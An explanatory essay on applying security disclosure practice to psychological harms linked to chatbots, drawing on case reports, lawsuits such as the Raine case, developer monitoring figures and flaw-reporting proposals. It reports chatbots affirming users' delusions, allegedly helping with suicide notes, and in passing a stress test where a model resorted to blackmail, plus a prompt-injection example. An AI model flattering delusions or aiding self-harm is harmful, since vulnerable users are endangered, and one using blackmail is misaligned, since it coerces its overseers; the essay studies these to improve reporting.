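# Applying Security Disclosure Practices to Psychological Harms from Chatbots

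## The harms, the security practices and the question

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling faults in software. A researcher who finds a fault tells the software's maker privately, the maker repairs it, and the two then publish what was wrong so that users know to install the repair and other makers can check their own products. Security researchers and companies developed this practice over decades, mostly for faults that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. Families, psychiatrists and lawyers have described users who became delusional, suicidal or dependent on an AI chatbot after long conversations with it, but there is no equally settled routine for handling these cases. AI developers could treat them the way software companies treat security faults, or the way drug makers treat side effects, which is a different process with different requirements.

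The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that offers the chatbot to users. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both. Psychological harm means a serious worsening of a person's mental state or behaviour to which chatbot use may have contributed. The definition includes "may" because it is still unsettled in almost every case how much the chatbot contributed, and excluding the unsettled cases would leave almost nothing to report.

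### The harms

Most reports concern suicidal crises, emotional dependence, or delusions (false beliefs that a person holds against all evidence) that a chatbot reinforces. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists less obvious changes, such as compulsive use, broken sleep, withdrawal from other people, and attention that narrows around the chatbot. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that clinicians view intense attachment to a chatbot as a possible behavioural addiction, though not a recognised diagnosis, that could interact with an existing vulnerability to psychosis. Frances and Ramos add self-harm, eating disorders and violent impulses in their *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*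 (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They call their survey "necessarily anecdotal", and some of its entries come from testers who posed as patients, so no real patient was harmed in those cases.

In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), San Francisco clinicians Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with no earlier psychosis or mania. After 36 hours with too little sleep, she began using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left a digital version of himself for her to find. Some replies included a warning that the program could never replace him. Others described "digital resurrection tools", and one read, "You're not crazy." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusion cleared on antipsychotic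 medication, and she went home after seven days. It returned three months later, and she needed a second, shorter stay.

The clinicians confirmed from the chat logs that the chatbot affirmed her belief. It is much less clear how much the affirmation mattered. Ms. A had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant, had barely slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped the first delusion to form. The second arose largely without its encouragement, which they count as support for the opposite view, that the chatbot's role was coincidental. This uncertainty is the reason for the cautious label "AI-associated psychosis". UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* explains that the term refers to delusions that emerge alongside chatbot use, often intense use, and is not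 a formal diagnosis. Other cases also involve other possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a London patient in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but whose doctors attributed his mania to substance use.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. They found the conversations about a week after his death, when they searched his phone for signs of bullying or trouble on social media. They sued OpenAI in August 2025. Neither side disputes that Adam had discussed suicide with the chatbot.

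Adam's family and OpenAI disagree about what the conversations did to him. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that the chatbot went from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach", encouraged his son to isolate himself from his family, and offered to write the suicide note. According to the family's complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam. OpenAI replied in court that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's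 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The family's total and the company's could both come from the same transcripts, because a message that gives the number of a crisis line may also mention suicide. Neither total shows what Adam would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint's excerpts "require more context". The company filed the transcripts under seal, and by December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only a portion of them sealed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families' suits against OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court in December 2026.

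Dependence is harder to isolate because it tends to become public only after something worse has followed. *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, from The Public's Radio, reports that Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell died at 14, testified to Congress in the same week as Matthew Raine. She sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. According to Psychiatric Times, she claims that her son formed an intense and pathological relationship with a chatbot and killed himself in response to sexual and emotional abuse within it. This is a plaintiff's account, whereas Ms. A's case was described by clinicians who had access to both the patient and the logs.

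### Flaws, incidents and what lies between

The terms for reporting these cases come from several fields. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes a common reporting form for AI systems, uses "flaw" as its broadest term. It covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, a chatbot's behaviour can count as a flaw even if the developer never wrote a rule against it. A flaw does not require malice or a victim. The paper defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. Keeping "vulnerability" for its narrower security sense, which involves an attacker, is more useful. "Near miss", which is not among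 the paper's terms, comes from fields such as aviation, where crews report close calls as well as crashes.

One imaginary chatbot can supply an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows an undesirable effect, whether or not anyone has exploited it or come to harm | After several hundred messages, the chatbot stops questioning a user's claim that his neighbours spy on him and starts agreeing |
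| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | The same tendency, in a product with no limit on session length, at four in the morning, with a user who has not slept for two days |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security | A stranger can hide text in a web page that takes control of the chatbot's replies when it reads the page |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The user sets out to confront his neighbours, and his brother happens to phone and talks him round |
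| Incident | An event in which harm actually occurred | Nobody phones, the user barricades himself in his flat, and doctors admit him to hospital |

The last term is narrower than the one in *FLARE-AI*, where a policy violation can count as an incident without any injury or loss. Databases use the term even more broadly. For example, *Incident 1253* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, concerns OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence in a given week. The editors filed this statistic about a very large number of people as a single incident, and put "allegedly" in its title.

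### Two routines for learning from failure

Suppose a researcher discovers that a mail program will run any code hidden in an attached picture. She reports this privately to the maker, whose engineers repeat her steps and see the same result. The rest of the process depends on her being able to show the fault on demand. If other companies' products share the faulty component, a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can pass the report to all of them. The researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the engineers write a patch. When the patch is ready, the fault receives a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that a hospital in one country and a bank in another know they are checking for the same fault. If attackers used the fault to do serious damage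 before the patch was ready, the company may also publish a post-mortem, a written account of what happened, why nobody caught it and what will change.

Drug safety starts from the patient instead. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they are on sale, relies on reports of adverse events, which are bad outcomes that follow use of a product, whether or not the product is known to have caused them. A doctor whose patient faints a week after starting a new tablet can report the faint without proving that the tablet caused it. One such report is weak evidence, so regulators pool thousands of them and look for a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible causal link and warrants investigation, such as many more faints with this tablet than with similar ones. If the investigation supports the link, the remedy may be a warning on the packet, a lower dose, a limit on who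 should take the drug, or its withdrawal.

Frances and Ramos want regulators to model chatbot regulation on drug regulation, with public reporting of all adverse effects. Morrin and colleagues propose a more concrete scheme in which clinicians would file brief reports of suspected episodes, patients would donate their transcripts with consent, and researchers would ideally link both to health records such as hospital admissions and changes of medication. The aim is to get "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". The denominator here is the number of people who used the chatbot, which is needed to turn a count of people harmed into a rate.

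### Where the security comparison strains

A software vulnerability usually involves an outside attacker, whom developers can stop by patching the code. Psychological harm from a chatbot mostly involves no attacker and often has no obvious patch, because it develops over time through interactions between a particular person and a system that works as its developer built it.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, offer a provisional account of how chatbots may contribute to psychosis. They propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with two traits of chatbots: sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and hallucination, the fluent invention of falsehoods. If they are right, the same reply could leave one user unaffected and help cause psychosis in another, and an engineer could not tell which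 from the reply alone. Morrin and colleagues argue that risk often accumulates over a long dialogue, and that a person can deteriorate without the chatbot ever producing an overtly unsafe message. Even a complete transcript is limited evidence of a user's mental state, because two users can write similar lines in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

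The Raine case also offers little for a bug report to describe, because neither side blames a malfunction. The family's complaint calls the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", not a glitch. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes their lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI points to Adam's history before he used the product.

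It can be hard to tell from one patient's course whether a change to the model worked, even if it was a real improvement. ChatGPT switched Ms. A to a newer model, GPT-5, between her two episodes. She found it "much harder to manipulate", but she still relapsed. She had also come off her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep on a journey, so the relapse is weak evidence against the newer model. Some fixes may also carry risks. Many chatbots respond to talk of suicide by abruptly refusing to continue, and Morrin and colleagues note that a premature or imposed ending in psychotherapy is associated with poorer outcomes. They argue that developers should test these refusals before assuming they are safe, but do not claim that the psychotherapy findings prove them harmful.

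Still, the contrast is one of degree. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Morrin and colleagues note that in October 2025 it published a test of 40-turn conversations, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the exchange went on, while the October version stayed more stable. An engineer can reproduce, measure and repair such a fault, much as with the mail program. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced disturbing messages late in a long session with a journalist, the company similarly published an analysis and temporarily capped the length of sessions. The security routine therefore suits the model's behaviour reasonably well, but it suits the harm to the person much less well, because a developer could repair every fault that testers can reproduce and still not know whether fewer users were ending up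 in hospital.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. Nora is 38 and has no known psychiatric history. She talks with a general-purpose chatbot every night for six weeks, and in that time she comes to believe that strangers on her train are passing her coded messages. The chatbot affirms the belief, hesitantly at first and later without reserve. At the end of the sixth week her sister takes her to hospital, where doctors diagnose psychosis and admit her. The family has the whole transcript, and the developer updated the model twice during the weeks it covers.

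Nora's breakdown is an incident in the sense defined above, since harm occurred and chatbot use may have contributed. There is no sign of a vulnerability, because nobody attacked anything. The chatbot's readiness to affirm a delusion looks like a flaw, but that does not establish that the flaw made her ill. "No known history" is a weak assurance, since Pierre and colleagues warn that predisposing factors can go undetected until someone takes a careful clinical history. The transcript contains every message, but it does not show which version of the model produced each reply, and it includes little about Nora's sleep or whom she stopped seeing. If the replies became more agreeable in the third week, her sister cannot tell whether the cause was a model update or the length of the conversation. The developer could test this but does not know that Nora is in hospital.

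## How cases come to light

A software company usually hears about a vulnerability from someone who found it and can demonstrate it. When a chatbot user falls ill, there may be no such person. The user may not think anything is wrong, the family may not know about the chatbot, and the doctor may not ask. Some cases still become known through relatives, hospital notes, newspapers, lawsuits, complaints or the developer's own monitoring. Each route favours certain kinds of case, so the harm looks very different depending on which route the counts come from.

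### Users and families

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) reports on a survey of people who linked a mental health problem to a chatbot. The researchers excluded duplicates and answers with too little detail, which left 185 accounts, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user, mostly close relatives and partners. Of these accounts, 32.4% mentioned earlier mental illness, but only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four mentioned a death by suicide.

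In 40.5% of the accounts, the user had lost insight, the clinical term for no longer recognising that one is ill. These users see nothing to report until the episode ends, so relatives' accounts are especially important. Everyone who answered the survey already believed that a chatbot was involved, so it helps describe these episodes but is nearly useless for estimating how common they are or how often the chatbot made no difference.

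Ordinary product feedback is even less likely to catch a delusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users who had let the chatbot steer a value judgement or a decision tended to be dissatisfied afterwards, and some expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them kept rating their conversations favourably, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*. A developer that relied on thumbs-down ratings would therefore miss these users.

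Families notice lost sleep, withdrawal and odd talk, but they often do not see the chatbot conversations. In the autumn of 2024, Laura Reiley knew that her daughter Sophie Rottenberg, 29, was anxious and sleeping badly, but thought job hunting was the cause. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother learned only later what the conversations contained, including help with editing the suicide note. Her death could not have been counted as chatbot-related if nobody had opened the log, and there is no way to know how many other logs remain unopened.

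### Clinicians and their records

Clinicians can diagnose the illness, record when it began and look for other causes, as the doctors in the earlier case reports did, but they depend on the patient to tell them about the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that a doctor may know a patient uses a chatbot without knowing what the patient has typed into it, and treats this gap as missing clinical evidence. Shah and Morrin suggest that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, how often, for what purpose, and with what effect on work and relationships.

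Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks data from health providers are probably the best way to get a representative view of harm among patients. The main attempt so far comes from Denmark, where Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the records contained more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

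They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of the 126 patients. The most common was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Six patients had worsened suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had used the chatbot to fixate on calories, which aggravated their eating disorders. A few others had worsened mania or used the chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

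Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000 is about 0.07%, but that is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients who mentioned one unprompted and whose clinician wrote it down. The search terms also favoured one brand, so a note that named only Replika or Claude would not have matched. Both problems make 38 an undercount. The figure could also include patients who might have deteriorated without a chatbot, because the readers were judging potential harm from short notes. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He may well be right, but the study cannot measure how many cases it missed. It found more such notes over time, which he attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

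Some later accounts also differ from the study itself. Reiter gives the number of people as 1.5 million, close to the region's whole population and nearly thirty times the number of patients. According to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness, but the researchers say explicitly that they did not show this.

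### Journalists, courts and regulators

Most people who know about these harms learned of them from the news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in JMIR Mental Health, examined which kinds of cases the news covers. The researchers screened the first 100 results of each of their Google News searches and kept 71 articles in English or French that described a specific person's crisis. The search went back to November 2022, but every article they kept was published between September 2025 and January 2026.

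The 71 articles covered only 36 separate cases, and the review calculated its percentages by article, so a death covered by five newspapers counts five times as much as a hospital stay covered by one. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 concerned a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric admission. Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 concerned a death. The most common evidence was chat logs or screenshots (34 articles), and only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation for what had happened.

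By contrast, four of 185 accounts in the survey of users and relatives mentioned a death by suicide, and delusion was the most common problem in the Danish records. These differences could arise even if chatbots behaved the same way in all three groups, because newspapers cover deaths, hospitals treat living patients, and surveys reach people who are well enough to answer or have a relative who is.

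Lawsuits partly explain which cases newspapers cover. In the media review, of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded anything about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A complaint gives a reporter named people, a sequence of events and excerpts from the chats in one document. A case with a lawyer is therefore much more likely to become news, and a family has less reason to hire a lawyer if their son recovered after a week in hospital than if he died.

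Frances and Ramos searched more widely for their *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), covering academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025. They found material on about 30 chatbots, including harms that rarely reach a hospital or a court, such as the unwanted sexual advances that hundreds of Replika users reported. The report also includes the tests with pretend patients and an Anthropic stress test in which a model resorted to blackmail, though the stress test is not a case of psychological harm. Seven of the report's 23 references are to a single technology site, Futurism. The report is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but it has no counts to show which dangers are common.

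*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* was more systematic, narrowing 3,137 articles to 119. Even so, it had to combine conceptual papers, studies that asked chatbots questions from invented patients, and surveys that correlate heavy use with symptoms, and it could not cover patients whom nobody had studied.

Few cases reach court, but a lawsuit can reveal unusual detail. The family can describe what happened to the person, and a judge can order the developer to hand over its records. The court file then contains both the transcript and the outcome, which are seldom available together elsewhere. The public may not see that file, as with the sealed transcripts in the Raine case, and each side selects the passages that help its argument.

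People don't need a lawyer or a diagnosis to complain to a regulator. In the United States, anyone can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, so a complaint may describe an episode that never reached a hospital, a newspaper or a court. If the user lives alone, it may be the only record of the episode. But nobody examines the person who files the complaint. Complaints about delusions arrive through the same channel as complaints about refunds, and a user who is still deluded may report the imagined conspiracy rather than the chatbot's part in it. Complaints are more useful for spotting a new kind of problem than for counting how many people have it.

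Regulators can also demand evidence. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several US states had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to produce information, in an investigation of user safety. Such an order could give investigators transcripts and internal counts that no complainant has, but this material does not automatically become public.

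### The developer's own monitoring

OpenAI has access to far more conversations than any clinician or court, but for a long time it did not search them for distress. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes an investigations team that looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Users raised the alarm themselves, emailing OpenAI executives in March 2025 about strange, revelatory conversations, according to the MIT Media Lab's copy of that article. That month, a study of heavy users gave the company's safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and the idea was not pursued for months.

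By October 2025 OpenAI was publishing estimates. It writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the worrying signs and the replies it wants from the model, and outside clinicians review them. An automated system then flags conversations that fit the description. The share is the number of users with a flagged conversation in a given week divided by all users active that week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares below. The numbers of people are those shares of the 800 million weekly users that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month, as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported.

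| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three rows can't be added together, because one person can appear in more than one of them. Multiplying a row by 52 would not give a yearly figure either, since many of the same people may return week after week. OpenAI had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, when it published *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). With that many users, the same shares would mean at least 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others. This calculation assumes that the shares have stayed the same, but OpenAI has changed its models since October 2025,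 and it warned at the time that later measurements might not be comparable.

Anthropic's later *Disempowerment patterns* estimates that roughly one Claude conversation in 1,300, or 0.08%, had severe potential for "reality distortion", based on about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The rate is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania and the 0.07% from the Danish numbers only by coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted users and the Danish researchers counted psychiatric patients. Anthropic's category is also much wider than psychosis, since it covers any exchange that risks leaving a user with a distorted picture of reality.

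Rare signs are hard to count even with a good detector. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an invented example, 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The developer would then report that 0.16% of users show signs of psychosis, more than twice the true share of 0.07%, and most of the people counted would have shown none. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the 700. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector, so outsiders cannot tell whether its published shares are too high or too low.

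Even a perfect detector would count signs of distress rather than harm caused by the chatbot. Someone who tells a chatbot about a suicidal plan may have made the plan before the conversation, which may have helped, done damage or changed nothing. With hundreds of millions of users, a detector would find many people in crisis even if the chatbot always replied perfectly. It would also miss harm to users who become isolated or sleepless but type nothing that shows it. The share of users who show signs of distress indicates how many people a bad reply could reach. To learn how many people bad replies have hurt, the developer would have to know what happened to users afterwards and what would have happened without those replies.

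Reporting on the October figures also blurred the distinction between test results and ordinary use. ABC7 News wrote that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to resources such as crisis lines 9% of the time. The figure appears to come from a test in which the new model scored 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose such conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

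### Who holds the transcript and who knows the outcome

A developer that flags a conversation rarely learns what happened to the user afterward. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and can ban accounts. It also describes a model that gives a crisis line number to users who express suicidal intent. If the user then closes the window, the company cannot tell from the chat whether they called. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up even with reading the disturbing messages.

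Automation helps companies review large numbers of conversations. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI reviewers that search millions of conversations for misbehaviour by the model and note its "perceived impact on the user", including problems that users themselves seem to have missed. The company has also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next, which should make a user's slow decline easier to spot. But the reviewers infer the impact from the chat, which can't confirm how the user was actually affected.

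The same limit applies to OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Reuters story, nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but the figure only measures whether teenagers stopped chatting, not whether they went to sleep, which their parents might know.

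Alerts to parents could connect the company with the family, since a parent who receives one can check on the child. OpenAI offers them in the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August 2026. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert came. OpenAI replied that a link can take several hours to become active, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts could work. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced an alert. Repeating the tests on accounts linked several days earlier would settle much of the dispute. Even when alerts work, they inform the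 family without giving the company any information about the outcome.

Families and clinicians have the opposite problem, and obtaining the transcript solves only part of it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages in the logs of 19 users. The researchers could see the users' beliefs develop. Nine logs contained pseudoscientific theories, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. But for nine users, the researchers could not determine which model had written the replies. The developer is the obvious source of that information, and without it nobody can check whether a given version behaved worse than the previous one.

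Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley has asked OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. The request addresses the gap well because in these cases the outcome is known and the developer may still have the text. But unlike living patients who donate their transcripts, these users cannot consent, and some of them told the chatbot things precisely because they wanted nobody else to know.

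### Nora's case

Almost every route could easily miss Nora, the invented patient. During the six weeks she has no reason to complain, because the chatbot agrees with her about the messages on the train, and she may well give the app a good rating if it asks for one. Her doctors record a psychosis, and a search like the Danish one would find her only if somebody also typed "chatbot" or "ChatGPT" into her notes. She survived and nobody is suing, so a newspaper is unlikely to hear of her. But her sister, who saw the breakdown and has the transcript, could complain to a regulator or write to the developer. She could not tell them which version of the model wrote which reply.

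The developer can probably say, and its detector may have flagged Nora as early as the third week. If so, she was one of several hundred thousand people counted that week as showing possible psychosis or mania, and she was counted again in each of the next three weeks. In the seventh week she is in hospital without her phone, so she is no longer counted. In the developer's data she now looks the same as a user who got better or switched to a competitor.

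## Reporting a flaw to the developer

Nora's sister has six weeks of transcript and nobody obvious to send it to. By contrast, a researcher who finds a flaw in a mail program can usually find the maker's reporting address, knows roughly how long to keep the flaw private, and can turn to a neutral body if the maker ignores her. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed a similar process for AI systems. Developers now follow parts of it, but mostly for flaws that resemble security flaws.

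### Coordinated disclosure step by step

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), describes disclosure as a loop. Someone who finds a vulnerability decides what to do about it and whom to tell, then reconsiders both decisions after each step until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell. CERT/CC has handled vulnerability reports since 1988.

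In the simplest case, as with the mail program, the finder deals only with the vendor, the company that makes the product, and publishes the details once users can install the fix. A coordinator becomes useful when the vendor does not answer, or when several vendors' products share the fault. CERT/CC's staff first check the report. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, they may turn down a valid report because its severity is low or they lack the time. If they accept it, they contact the affected vendors and plan to publish after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows them to publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the fault, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard. A vendor that disputes the finding can add its own statement to the published note.

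Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software from Google and other companies, gives vendors longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, the vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch comes out, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If day 90 passes without a patch, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor can finish within another 14 days. The vendor has only seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the flaw against real people.

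Finders also need protection, because testing someone else's system can breach its terms of use or the law. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for faults in good faith. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, researchers may not break into other people's accounts, must avoid accessing user data, and cannot make payment a condition of disclosure. In return, Anthropic promises not to sue them and to acknowledge their reports within three business days, though it keeps the sole right to decide who has acted in good faith.

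### Why finders keep quiet

A published description of an unpatched fault is immediately useful to attackers but much less useful to ordinary users, who cannot repair the software themselves. This is the basic argument for the embargo, and it assumes that the vendor is working on a fix.

The deadline exists because some vendors are slow to act on reports or never do. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Attackers regularly found the same flaws on their own, so secrecy left users unknowingly exposed. By the team's own count in July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 vulnerabilities it reported under the deadline in time. This figure probably makes the policy look slightly more effective than it is, since the team acknowledges that some vendors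 prioritize its reports over others that carry no deadline. CERT/CC also sets a date because finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to publish by themselves to force the vendor to act.

Project Zero also thinks that publishing an unpatched fault helps attackers less than one would expect. Its reports usually cover one link in the chain of faults that an attack needs, and anyone able to build the rest could have used a different fault. This became harder to believe in 2026. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that AI took half an hour to work out from a patch how to attack machines that had not installed it, a job that used to take experienced engineers days. It is also getting harder to keep a flaw secret for long, even in security. According to the same article, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo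 with distributors of the Linux operating system over a flaw called "Dirty Frag", but third parties who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours.

### Extending the routine to AI

The proposal to extend the disclosure routine beyond security comes from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). It starts from the fact that a machine-learning model makes mistakes even when it works as intended. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one bad email that gets through, but has something to repair if someone discovers a trick that gets any email through. A developer would also not accept certain outputs even once. For cases between isolated mistakes and these clear flaws, somebody has to judge whether a collection of bad outputs amounts to a flaw.

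Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The later FLARE-AI paper uses a broader definition that also includes violations of unwritten policies. The narrower definition requires the developer to state the model's purpose and limits in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. Someone who finds a flaw would submit at least one input and the reply that the model should not have given, and explain how the reply contradicts the card. The developer would check that the samples support the complaint and then decide whether the complaint is in scope. If the developer rejects it, the finder could appeal to an independent panel.

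The panel is the largest departure from security practice. When a vendor rejects a security report, the finder can usually only publish it and hope that others agree. With a closed chatbot, the developer is often the only party that can tell whether ten alarming replies are typical or hand-picked, and it has an interest in the answer. Panel members could settle the dispute by examining the developer's confidential data without making it public. Cattell and colleagues expect that most reports would never reach the panel.

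A developer could still keep complaints out by describing its product narrowly. The proposal therefore includes a "common use" clause, which brings any use that has passed a set threshold into scope at regular reviews, even if the developer never intended it. The clause could matter a great deal for psychological harm, since people confide in chatbots that companies offer as general assistants. But much depends on the threshold, which could be a share of users or an absolute number. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. A threshold of 1% of users would exclude them, but a threshold of 100,000 people would include them, because they number more than a million.

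Once the developer accepts a report, it would keep the samples and rerun them on later versions of the model, because a flaw can come back after an update. Cattell and colleagues arranged a trial of the scheme at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, with model cards, a platform for reports and a panel of independent experts. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. The people who filed reports were red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and they had software to help them produce statistically valid samples, so the trial is much weaker evidence that a patient's relative could do the same.

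*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT, Ruth Appel of Stanford and colleagues, makes a broader proposal, which Stanford HAI summarises in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Longpre objects that reports now tend either to reach developers by discreet email and get lost, or to appear on social media as public shaming, and that neither ensures a repair. The paper calls for a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce and rank flaws, and for safe harbours that protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Account protection would be especially useful for research on psychological harm, because a psychologist who poses as a suicidal user to test a chatbot produces the kind of conversation that developers monitor for, and could lose her account.

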